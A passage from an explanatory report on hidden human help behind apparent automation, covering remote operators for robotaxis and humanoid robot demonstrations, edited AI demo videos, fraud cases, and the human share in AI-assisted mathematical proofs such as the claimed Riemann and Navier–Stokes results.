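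In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing all its Fresh and Go shops. *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI* (Parrish, 2026) describes this as a retreat from a costly grocery strategy. The closures aren't evidence about the reviewers, since shops can lose money whether or not their software works.

### Four jobs for the people behind a machine

The phrase "humans in the loop" covers at least four arrangements. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the people stopped working.

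| What people do | Example | If they stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Nate's purchasing assistants | Orders would stop |
| Handle failures | Remote assistants for driverless taxis | Most cars would drive on, but some would get stuck |
| Check the results | Amazon's receipt reviewers | Receipts would still go out, with more mistakes |
| Label training data | Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers | Nothing would change until the next model |

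People label data before the system performs the task, so a system trained on their labels can still act unaided. People who handle failures make choices during the task, and they become hidden help if the company conceals them. Handling failures differs from doing the task only in degree, and if people handle 95% of a company's orders as "edge cases", they are doing the task.

Driverless taxis show how much this degree can vary. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, then owned by General Motors, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Both figures can be true, though the first sounds much worse. At an average of 15 miles an hour in city traffic, a taxi covers 2.5 to 5 miles in 10 to 20 minutes, and 27 seconds of help every 15 minutes is 3% of the time.

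In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, far too few to drive them all remotely. Waymo says its assistants respond to requests from the cars and suggest routes around obstacles, while the software keeps control of the driving. The staffing ratio is good evidence that the cars mostly drive themselves, but it doesn't show how well they would drive without help. Even if each car needed an assistant only once a day to avoid getting stuck, the whole fleet would be stranded daily without them.

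### Builder.ai's 700 engineers

A belief in hidden workers can spread from one company to another. Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* argued that stories about human intervention in driverless cars had helped the Amazon story catch on.

The same thing seems to have happened with Builder.ai, a London startup that sold custom-made apps. It became insolvent in May 2025, weeks after the charges against Saniger. A post on X claimed that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India, and news sites around the world repeated the claim. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, at first believed it too, but former Builder.ai engineers later told him the company had built a real code generator using commercial language models. Human developers also worked on customers' apps, but they didn't pose as a chatbot.

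Former engineers may want to defend their own work, but their account is more plausible than the viral story. A person can't type a hundred lines of code in a few seconds, as a language model can, so 700 people would have imitated one poorly. Anyone who used the assistant could have checked how fast it answered.

So the claim about Natasha was false, though Builder.ai had given people reasons to distrust it. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had exaggerated how much of its app-building AI did and that people did most of the work. Nate's exposure also made it reasonable to think hidden human labour was a little more likely at other AI startups. But it couldn't show who had written Builder.ai's code, and most people who repeated the story had no evidence from inside the company.

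The viral story also drew attention away from the better-supported complaint that Builder.ai had greatly overstated its sales, which a company can do even if its AI is real. Prosecutors made a similar allegation about another company, iLearningEngines, in an indictment unsealed in April 2026. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), prosecutors presented the case as one about the AI boom, but the charges concern fake customers, who allegedly supplied at least 90% of the company's reported revenue.

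### People who secretly used AI

By 2026, some people were also passing off AI work as their own. Companies that train language models pay people to write and rate answers because they want human judgment. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

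Two of Cox's sources worked through Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors. Mercor said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead of a single clue. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The speed clue is the reverse of the one at Nate, where slowness suggested a hidden person.

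The experiment by Russell and colleagues gives this method some support, because people who often used language models were very good at recognizing AI-written prose. But the researchers knew where each article came from, so they could check the readers' answers. Contractors in Cox's account post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI, and one said the answer is usually yes. If nobody finds out who wrote the example, agreement among colleagues doesn't show that they are right. The reviewers also have instructions not to reveal why they suspect someone, which makes cheating harder but also makes it difficult for an honest contractor to answer the charge.

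### Is the era of hidden workers over?

O'Connor ends her July 2026 article by claiming that the era of humans pretending to be machines is over and the era of machines pretending to be humans has begun. She notes that language models can now do many of the simple computer tasks that companies used to send to crowd workers. Amazon had announced that Mechanical Turk would close to new customers on July 30. Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys and research, has tried to catch AI agents by tracking cursor movements and asking questions that an AI could probably answer but a human shouldn't be able to.

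She is probably right about work like Nate's. AI agents can now fill in web forms, so a startup would have little reason to secretly hire hundreds of people to do it. But Mechanical Turk's decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Its buyers knew they were paying people, so the decline shows only that demand for openly human work has fallen. A fall in hidden human work would be harder to detect, because companies that hide their workers don't announce when they lay them off.

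The claim is also too broad. Companies have a motive to hide human workers wherever customers will pay for a machine that doesn't fully work yet, and in 2026 that includes robots, some of which have remote operators. Owners of Moltbook agents could write posts themselves and let readers believe the agents wrote them. The lack of a newer court case like Nate's doesn't show that no company is doing the same thing, since Nate was out of business before anyone brought charges.

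### What courts can show, and how late

Outside observers almost never get evidence like the Slack message of June 2021. It is dated, and someone who worked on the automation sent it to Saniger, who was describing that automation to investors. It therefore shows what he knew more directly than any test of the app could. Investigators can demand such messages, along with payrolls and bank records, and can question the people who wrote them.

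This evidence shows what people intended better than it shows what the machine could do. A court trying Saniger has to decide whether he knowingly misled investors about something that mattered to them. It doesn't need to determine how many purchases Nate's AI could have completed under favorable conditions, and the SEC's complaint contains no test of that. The SEC also chose which records to include in the complaint. Saniger's lawyers may be able to show what "automation rate" meant inside the company, or produce other messages that support a different account.

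Many cases end before anyone has to argue such points. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had called its product fully automated without disclosing that it needed people to complete transactions. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty, according to Cohen and colleagues, whose law firm represented it. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled on similar terms in 2024 over AI they allegedly didn't have, but paid $225,000 and $175,000. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company, pleaded guilty in a case involving invented results for its AI fraud detector and was sentenced to a year and a day. Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first over a company's claims about its AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

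Investors have begun suing on their own, filing 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. These suits also tend to come late, because shareholders seldom sue before they lose money.

In Nate's case, more than five years passed between Saniger's 93% to 97% answer and the charges against him, almost three of them after The Information's report. The SEC may have been close to running out of time. In February 2025 Saniger agreed to pause the time limit on the SEC's claims for two weeks. If a five-year limit ran from the first fund's payment on March 27, 2020, the pause moved the deadline to April 10, 2025, and the SEC filed on April 9.

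The fund that asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to step in was asking the right question, but it accepted the number he gave. It could have asked to see the records of individual orders, with the time and the name or program behind each one. Saniger might have refused and called them a trade secret, as he allegedly did with his own staff, but the fund could then have declined to invest its $4 million.

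## Staged demonstrations and robots opened on stage

Nate's investors never saw the people who filled in its order forms. The audience at a robot demonstration can see the machine, but can't tell from watching it pour a drink whether a person or software is controlling its arm.

### Three ways to control a robot

A preprogrammed robot performs a fixed sequence of movements, as many dancing robots do. An autonomous robot chooses its movements as it goes along, using its own sensors and software. A teleoperated robot follows a human operator, who may wear a motion-capture suit or a virtual-reality headset so that the robot can copy their arm and hand movements.

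One robot can combine software control with human control. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, explains that a remote operator can't keep a walking robot upright, because balance takes constant small corrections and the operator doesn't feel the robot tipping. Software has to make those corrections, although a person can still steer.

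*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) describes a common three-layer design in which one AI model looks at the scene and decides what to do, a second turns the decision into commands, and a controller moves the body. The paper's own system omits the middle layer. OpenAI's GPT Astra directs a humanoid robot by calling ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw out spoiled cartons of milk and juice. A hidden person could make the decisions in a system like this while software handled the grasping, so whether it is autonomous needs a separate answer for each layer.

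Two simple tests would usually separate the three kinds of control.

| Test | Preprogrammed | Autonomous | Teleoperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup just before the robot grasps it | Reaches for the old place | Adjusts, if its software is good enough | Operator adjusts |
| Cut the robot's outside connection | Carries on | Carries on, if its software runs on board | Stops following the operator |

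Audiences seldom get to try either test, so they look for signs of an operator, the clearest of which is a glimpse of the operator's body. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. Quartz reports that viewers noticed a hand slipping into the frame as someone guided the robot.

Most signs of human control are in how a robot moves and speaks. Hubicki said that he and other roboticists could tell immediately that people were controlling Optimus at a later event, because of how it moved its upper body. The robots also had different voices and answered without delay, with gestures. *Were Tesla's Optimus Robots actually Autonomous (or Remote-Controlled by Humans)?*, a blog post on hamy.xyz, pointed to the tiny corrections a robot made as it poured a drink, which seemed more natural for a person than for a machine.

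Such signs are getting less reliable because companies train robots on recordings of teleoperation. A robot that has learned by imitating people may also pick up their hesitations and mannerisms.

### Optimus behind the bar

The event Hubicki was discussing took place near Los Angeles on October 10, 2024. Optimus robots walked out among Tesla's guests, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Musk told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn, adding, "Whatever you can think of, it will do."

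He didn't mention on the webcast that people were helping. According to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, a Bloomberg story, the robots used AI to walk by themselves, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Hubicki's argument about balance independently supports their claim about the walking.

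Some guests learned during the event that humans were helping the robots. In one video, apparently from the event, a robot bartender acknowledges that a human is assisting it, and Hubicki said that none of the operators lied when a guest asked directly. But the operators were out of sight, and a guest who didn't ask could easily leave believing the robots were acting on their own. The investor Gene Munster later said the robots had "fooled" him. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought before the event.

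Attendees began posting afterwards that humans had helped the robots. The following Wednesday, Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*. But this had not been obvious to a professional investor at the event.

Tesla had two legitimate reasons for using operators, but neither justified keeping them out of sight. A heavy robot can hurt someone just by falling over, and one of Bloomberg's sources said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, too late to get the software ready.

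The event was still decent evidence about the hardware, since a robot that can pour a drink under human control has good enough hands and arms for the job. The mistake was to credit the software with what the operators did. Hubicki thought the main question was how Tesla compared with its competitors in autonomous control, and that anyone who didn't know about the operators would have overestimated the company's progress by years.

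Tesla posted a new video that Thursday, with captions describing how Optimus explored unfamiliar spaces autonomously. The NESS welcomed the captions but pointed out that the video, filmed in a controlled setting, showed only some of what the robots had done at the event, and that nobody outside Tesla knew how many takes it had needed.

### The fall in Miami

In December 2025, an Optimus robot was handing out water bottles at Autonomy Visualized, a Tesla event in Miami. It knocked some over, raised both hands towards its head and fell backward. People who saw the video online thought the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset, which would mean that an operator had quit without disconnecting the robot first.

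Nobody outside Tesla has established the cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, wrote that what had happened was unknown, and Tesla did not immediately answer questions. In October of that year, Musk had said that Optimus was doing kung fu under AI control, with nobody operating it, but he was talking about other appearances.

The headset theory is reasonable. Tesla had used remote operators at a public event before, so remote control was already fairly likely, and the theory explains a gesture that served no obvious purpose. But Tesla had also trained its robots using workers in headsets and motion-capture suits. An autonomous robot might have learned the movement from them, or its balancing software might have thrown its arms up as it began to tip. Tesla could probably settle the matter with a record of what was sending commands to the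 robot in those few seconds.

### Two films and what their makers later admitted

A company that releases a video can also choose the best take and edit out any human help. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through California with a man behind the wheel. It opened with the text "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk tweeted that there was "no human input at all".

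In July 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made the film. Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023). Drivers took control during test runs, and a car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot during an attempt to show that it could park itself. Elluswamy said the film did not show what customers could buy in 2016 and that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

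His testimony that drivers intervened concerns the test runs, so it doesn't prove that anyone touched the wheel in the finished film. The opening text might be literally true of the footage. But viewers couldn't know about the map or the failed runs, and would naturally take the film as evidence about the cars Tesla was selling. The Drive notes that Musk had reportedly told staff the publicity would present the film as showing what the system would be able to do, but the opening text was entirely in the present tense.

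The New York Times had reported the map and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. A named insider confirmed the details only as a result of a lawsuit.

In December 2023 Google released a video introducing its AI model Gemini. In it, a person drew pictures, moved objects around and played hand games while Gemini appeared to watch and spoke about them. There was no live conversation. Google told Bloomberg that it had made the demonstration by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

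The text prompts also contained help that the film left out. Gemini recognized a game of rock, paper, scissors from a prompt that included the words "Hint: it's a game." In another scene it seemed to invent a game using a map and a rubber duck, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that Google had first given it detailed instructions and an example.

Google had disclosed some of how it made its Gemini demo video. The company's blog post showed the prompts, and the video's opening text mentioned "showing it a series of images", which DailyAI admitted missing in *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023). According to Business Insider, only the YouTube description noted that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. Chief executive Sundar Pichai shared the video on X, where his post got more than 7 million views.

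Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the film in Fortune (2023) as "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. Her defense covered only the words on the screen, but people had been impressed by Gemini's speed and by how it seemed to work out for itself what it was looking at, and the film was misleading about both.

AI assistants can now hold spoken conversations about live video, and driverless taxis carry passengers every day. This later success doesn't make either film accurate about what the technology could do in 2016 or 2023, which is what investors and customers were trying to judge at the time.

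### What cutting open IRON proved

On November 5, 2025, the Chinese electric car maker XPeng presented its new humanoid robot, IRON, in Guangzhou. It walked across the stage like a fashion model, and many viewers decided that it was a woman in a suit. One commenter claimed to see her ears through the fabric. The suspicion had a precedent in Musk's 2021 introduction of Optimus, where the "robot" on stage was a man in a spandex suit, according to New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage*.

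The next morning XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of IRON's insides, including lattice-like artificial muscles, mechanical hand joints and microphones in the head. According to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*, that evening the company switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering on its leg, exposing the machinery underneath. He Xiaopeng said he hoped it was the last time they would need to prove the robot was real.

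Some people still weren't convinced. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot* reports that online skeptics now proposed a person with a prosthetic leg.

Cutting open the robot's lower leg did not strictly rule out a human performer inside. A performer could be missing a lower leg, so opening the chest would have been a better test. XPeng chose which part to expose, as Maelzel did with the Turk's cabinet. The video of the robot's insides covered more of the body, but viewers had to trust that it showed the same robot.

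The prosthetic theory is still very unlikely. XPeng would have had to find an amputee who could walk like a model, fit them with an artificial leg that looked like the company's own machinery, and risk exposure in front of reporters. The doubters first said the robot was a person in a suit, and they changed that theory only after the cut showed something it didn't predict.

The cut is good evidence that IRON is a machine, but it doesn't show who or what controlled it, because a preprogrammed, autonomous or teleoperated robot would have the same joints under its skin. XPeng says IRON can walk, gesture and keep its balance autonomously. But even if software kept IRON upright, somebody may have scripted the walk in advance or directed it from offstage. New Mobility News reported that the showings were tightly choreographed and that no raw footage had appeared of the robot performing elsewhere.

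Because people were arguing about whether a woman was inside the robot, XPeng could answer them completely without showing whether the robot was acting without human help, which is the question that matters for capability.

### UBTech, Figure and the unedited take

A week after IRON's debut, the Shenzhen company UBTech posted a film of hundreds of its Walker S2 robots turning their heads in unison and marching into shipping containers. On November 14 Brett Adcock, who runs the American robotics company Figure, wrote that the robot in front was real but everything behind it was fake. He said the reflections of ceiling lights on the robots' heads showed that the imagery was computer-generated.

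UBTech replied that the footage was "100 percent real" and released what it described as an unedited, single-take clip with the original sound. *Doubts on China's robotics strength* (Global Times, 2025) presents UBTech's side, and *‘It is fake’* (Ngo, 2025) also reports the exchange. Neither mentions an independent inspection.

Adcock knows robots well, but spotting computer graphics takes different expertise, and he was judging a competitor. A shiny curved head reflects different lamps depending on its position and angle, so odd reflections are weak evidence that the footage was computer-generated. UBTech's longer take is better evidence that it was real, though it came from the company under suspicion.

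If the footage is real, UBTech had built many robots that could move together, which robots can be preprogrammed to do. The footage didn't show that they could do a factory job well. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that in January 2026 the company itself said the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker.

Adcock then faced similar doubts about his own robots. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed three humanoids taking turns to pick up packages and place them on a conveyor belt with the barcodes facing down. The livestream began as an eight-hour shift and ran for days. When a robot paused or touched its head, viewers again suspected that an operator with a headset was controlling it, but Adcock denied this.

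The Rundown Robotics put the total at more than 140,000 packages in about 110 hours. That is about one every 2.8 seconds, close to the three seconds Adcock gave as human speed. A long livestream makes it very hard to hide failures, and viewers saw some. The roboticist Ayanna Howard noted packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She also pointed out that the robots were doing only a small part of the work of sorting packages.

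The length of a demonstration is much weaker evidence against teleoperation, because operators can work in shifts. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* found it unconvincing that an operator in a headset was controlling the robots, partly because Figure had "no reason to lie". But a company that wants to sell autonomous robots does have a reason. The better argument is that a gesture is poor evidence of a human operator when the software may have learned it from people, and nobody seems to have produced stronger evidence against Figure.

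### Rules that make teams say who is in control

Robot competitions can't leave the audience to guess whether a robot is autonomous, because the form of control affects the result. At Beijing's humanoid robot half-marathon in April 2026, autonomous and remote-controlled robots ran the same course and were ranked together, but the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. A remote-controlled robot that finished in 50 minutes therefore ranked level with an autonomous one that took an hour. About 40% of teams chose autonomous navigation, according to Belt and Road Portal.

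The rule also gives teams a reason to hide an operator. *Who is Winner?* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) explains that a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded violations, while chips and pressure mats timed it automatically.

The 2025 rules of the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, allowed remote control except in dance and freestyle gymnastics. For 2026, the organizers limited the 100-meter race to fully autonomous robots, according to an announcement by Beijing Municipal Government (2026).

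In RoboCupRescue, a competition for rescue robots, a robot earns extra points for crossing the course from one end zone to the other without its operator touching the controls (RoboCup, 2026). Every team faces the same apparatus at the same difficulty, and trials last long enough for a capable robot to repeat the task many times, so judges can measure its reliability.

Companies label their own videos less consistently. Robohub's *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research* (2012) records roboticists asking for labels on teleoperation and sped-up footage. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as autonomous, and one was partly labeled. Five had no label either way, and the site had not checked the tenth. The sample is small, and a label shows only what the company claims.

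Labeling only the autonomous parts can also mislead. When the company 1X launched its home robot NEO in October 2025, its film marked two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO answered the door and put away dishes. People remotely controlled the robot in much of the rest, but viewers who didn't know the convention had no reason to think the unlabeled scenes were teleoperated. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that everything the film presented as AI was completely autonomous, but It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that many people felt betrayed. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* says more directly that people operate the robots in most of the videos in the company's YouTube series.

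### What a viewer would need

*It Can Think* advises anyone watching such footage to credit the robot with what it visibly does "and literally nothing else". This is a good way to avoid assuming that a robot that folds T-shirts can also fold a sweatshirt. But it gives a teleoperated robot too much credit, because the machine may not be able to do even what the video shows without its operator.

A viewer would need unedited footage of the whole robot at normal speed to judge what it can do by itself. Such footage would have exposed the pauses between Gemini's answers and any point where a driver took over from the Tesla. Someone outside the company should also choose the task, preferably on the day of the demonstration. XPeng could rehearse IRON's walk in advance, which it couldn't have done if a stranger had asked the robot to fetch a particular chair.

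A company that demonstrates a robot should report every attempt, including those made before the cameras were running. Figure did something like this in September 2026, when it tested a robot in 30 homes that were new to the robot and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded 56% of the time. Figure designed and ran the test itself, but the result is still more informative than a flawless film. A perfect record means little if it is short. After ten successes in ten attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 74%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

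Viewers need a statement of who controlled what. For the Optimus demonstration in 2024, it might have read: "Software keeps the robots balanced and walking. Employees in another room control their arms and speak for them." An independent observer could check such a statement by watching the operators' room and the commands sent to the robots during the demonstration.

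## Records of the human part in AI mathematics

An observer can check for human help with a drink-pouring robot by standing in the operators' room, but there is no similar place to watch a mathematician and an AI model work out a proof over weeks of typed conversation. The public gets a finished argument, and its correctness does not depend on who thought of it.

Many recent AI proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results and a few standard axioms. An author who skips a step must fill the gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean lists among the theorem's dependencies. If the kernel accepts every step, the main remaining doubt is whether the statement in the code means what mathematicians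 mean by it. The kernel checks a line the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it, so a successful check doesn't show who found the proof.

De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, proving a new theorem required understanding the ideas that make it true. So someone who could explain a new proof at a blackboard and answer questions about it had quite likely found it. Computers can now check proofs that nobody understands, so an author may be unable to explain the proof.

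### Ten problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a misrepresentation. He lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he didn't know of. Weil deleted the post.

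The machine received false credit for work that people had already published. They did not know they were helping it, and nobody had helped it in secret. Finding the papers was still useful, because an old solution can be hard to spot if its author used different terms or was working on something else.

Lean would not have detected the mistake, because the old proofs could all have passed its checks. Only a literature search can detect it, and a search that finds nothing cannot fully prove that no earlier proof exists. A model may also reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it, so the person who prompted it may honestly believe the proof is new.

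### Rules about who may help

Terence Tao later kept a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It lists solutions that came mainly from an AI separately from joint work with people, literature searches and translations of known proofs into Lean. Tao warned readers that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that people seldom report failed attempts. Like the best parts of GPT-3's eight articles, a list of successes therefore can't show how often the AI failed.

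The First Proof test addressed uncertainty about human help by fixing its questions in advance. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They had already solved all ten but held back the answers for about a week. A proof counted only if the AI produced it without relying on a person for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem. When the organizers ran publicly available models once on each question, the models solved two of the ten.

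OpenAI tried the questions on an unreleased model and at first thought six of its answers were probably right, but later lowered the count to five. It said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems. Tao had imagined a team leader giving much the same help at the math olympiad. OpenAI disclosed this help, so it wasn't hidden, but the five can't be compared directly with the organizers' two.

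The second round was stricter. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes ten new questions and four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic "harnesses" (programs that run a model through repeated attempts and checks). Each system got the questions once and returned its solutions with no further contact. The organizers later released the solutions, costs, referee reports and logs. This is much better evidence that nobody helped than a company's description of its own run.

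But a one-shot test leaves out deciding which questions are worth trying and when to give up, which is a large part of research. The organizers knew that every question had an answer, and mathematicians usually don't know that about the questions they work on.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva's own project still involved those choices, and they reported them. They gave a model five hard problems in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. Two other mathematicians had proposed four of the problems, and one of the Acuavivas had proposed the fifth. Acuaviva and Acuaviva say that no mathematician supplied the next lemma (a smaller result used in proving a larger one) or decided how the model should use what it had found so far. But people chose which outputs to promote, checked the proofs and fixed minor mistakes. Readers can see what people changed by comparing the printed proofs with the original AI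 outputs, which the pair put on a website.

### From guide to follower in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released the proof only in Lean.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines. Every file compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. The Lean community also certified the proof the day after its release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) links its checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had raised about a week earlier. Buzzard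 asked whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians have in mind, whether the files compile, whether they really prove that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a kernel bug. None of these questions is about where the ideas came from. The main source on that is Alpöge's announcement, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

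The proof derives from an argument by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by building a function that equals zero at every solution. A function of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 zeros, but if each solution counts as a zero ten times, there can be at most 120 solutions. This repeated counting, called multiplicity, makes the method powerful. Finding a zero's multiplicity normally involves taking derivatives, and nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers.

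Alpöge wrote that he had recognized Stepanov's method, without the multiplicity, in an argument that OpenAI had included among its AI results. The project's starting point may therefore have come partly from a competitor's AI, and Alpöge's contribution was to see what the argument might lead to. By his account, he and Claude then combined two ideas in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and he chose the next step: "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting".

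The roles then changed in a new setting that involved theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would stand in for one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining together √X lifts, which is 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and said there were tens of comparable moments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he had little mastery of this area.

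By this account, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude found many of the decisive later steps. It's less clear who did what in between. Alpöge says that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine" chains of theta lifts, but he doesn't say who first suggested them. He also praised 17 people by name without explaining what any of them contributed.

Alpöge's account is generous to Claude, which meant giving up some of his own credit for solving the most famous problem in mathematics. Few people would do that lightly. But his employer sells Claude and benefits from a story in which the model outpaces a leading number theorist.

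### How much Alpöge mattered

Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to people on social media who thought AI had solved the problem alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the solution had taken months of extensive human guidance, and that current AI could not have found it alone, "as far as I can tell". He quoted Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI mathematics, who said that Alpöge had made the right choices at the right time.

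Marcus is right that Alpöge did much more than type in the problem, but it is harder to establish whether the work took months. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement's timeline covers six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, though Alpöge and Claude had been working together on other mathematics before that.

Marcus's stronger claim, that AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, doesn't follow from the announcement. Alpöge's account shows that he guided Claude, but not that Claude needed the guidance. An attempt without human help would be better evidence of whether it did. Even if Claude needed an expert's guidance, another mathematician might have been able to provide it.

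Mowshowitz puts Claude's name before Alpöge's in his title and uses the question "How Much Did Levent Matter Here?" as a heading. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Marcus expects much less to carry over to other fields, because few of them have anything like Lean to check the answers. This disagreement is mostly about capability, so someone could accept Alpöge's whole account and still agree with either Yudkowsky or Marcus.

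Claude had already proved a lesser result on a related problem in August, after someone asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that an unreleased research version of Claude wrote the paper. Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write it and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings.

After the discovery, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the work to understand it, while another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version. This later work didn't help find the result. But the result was much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis, so it is weak evidence of what Claude could have done without Alpöge in the autumn.

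### Two accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof

People gave conflicting accounts of the human part in another famous proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a million-dollar prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a solution in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

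Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge. Willison writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that, by their account, they worked for almost a year, made heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. They published their results in a hurry, along with a statement by Buckmaster about his dealings with OpenAI.

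Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI staff first told him they had just given the model the problem. They had also told Alpöge that there was very little human input. During the same call, he says, other members of the team corrected them. A team had worked on the problem, starting with the version that has no outside force. They had first given the model easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had also used Codex to write the prompt Buckmaster had seen.

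Both descriptions could be true. The final prompt might have contained little besides the problem, even though people had already chosen which version to attempt and which easier problems to try first. A log of the successful run would support the first description but leave out most of the choices in the second.

Adding the force may have been the most important choice. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed that approach, and Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else using it on this problem. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about his work. If so, the rumor could have been a valuable hint even if it contained no mathematics, because knowing that someone has succeeded with an approach is a good reason to keep trying it.

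The overlap may be innocent. The official description of the prize problem includes versions with a force, so OpenAI's team or its model could have found that option there. Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen the proof, did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone. His statement is also one man's account of private conversations, and his collaborator worked for OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI's dated prompts would settle much of this.

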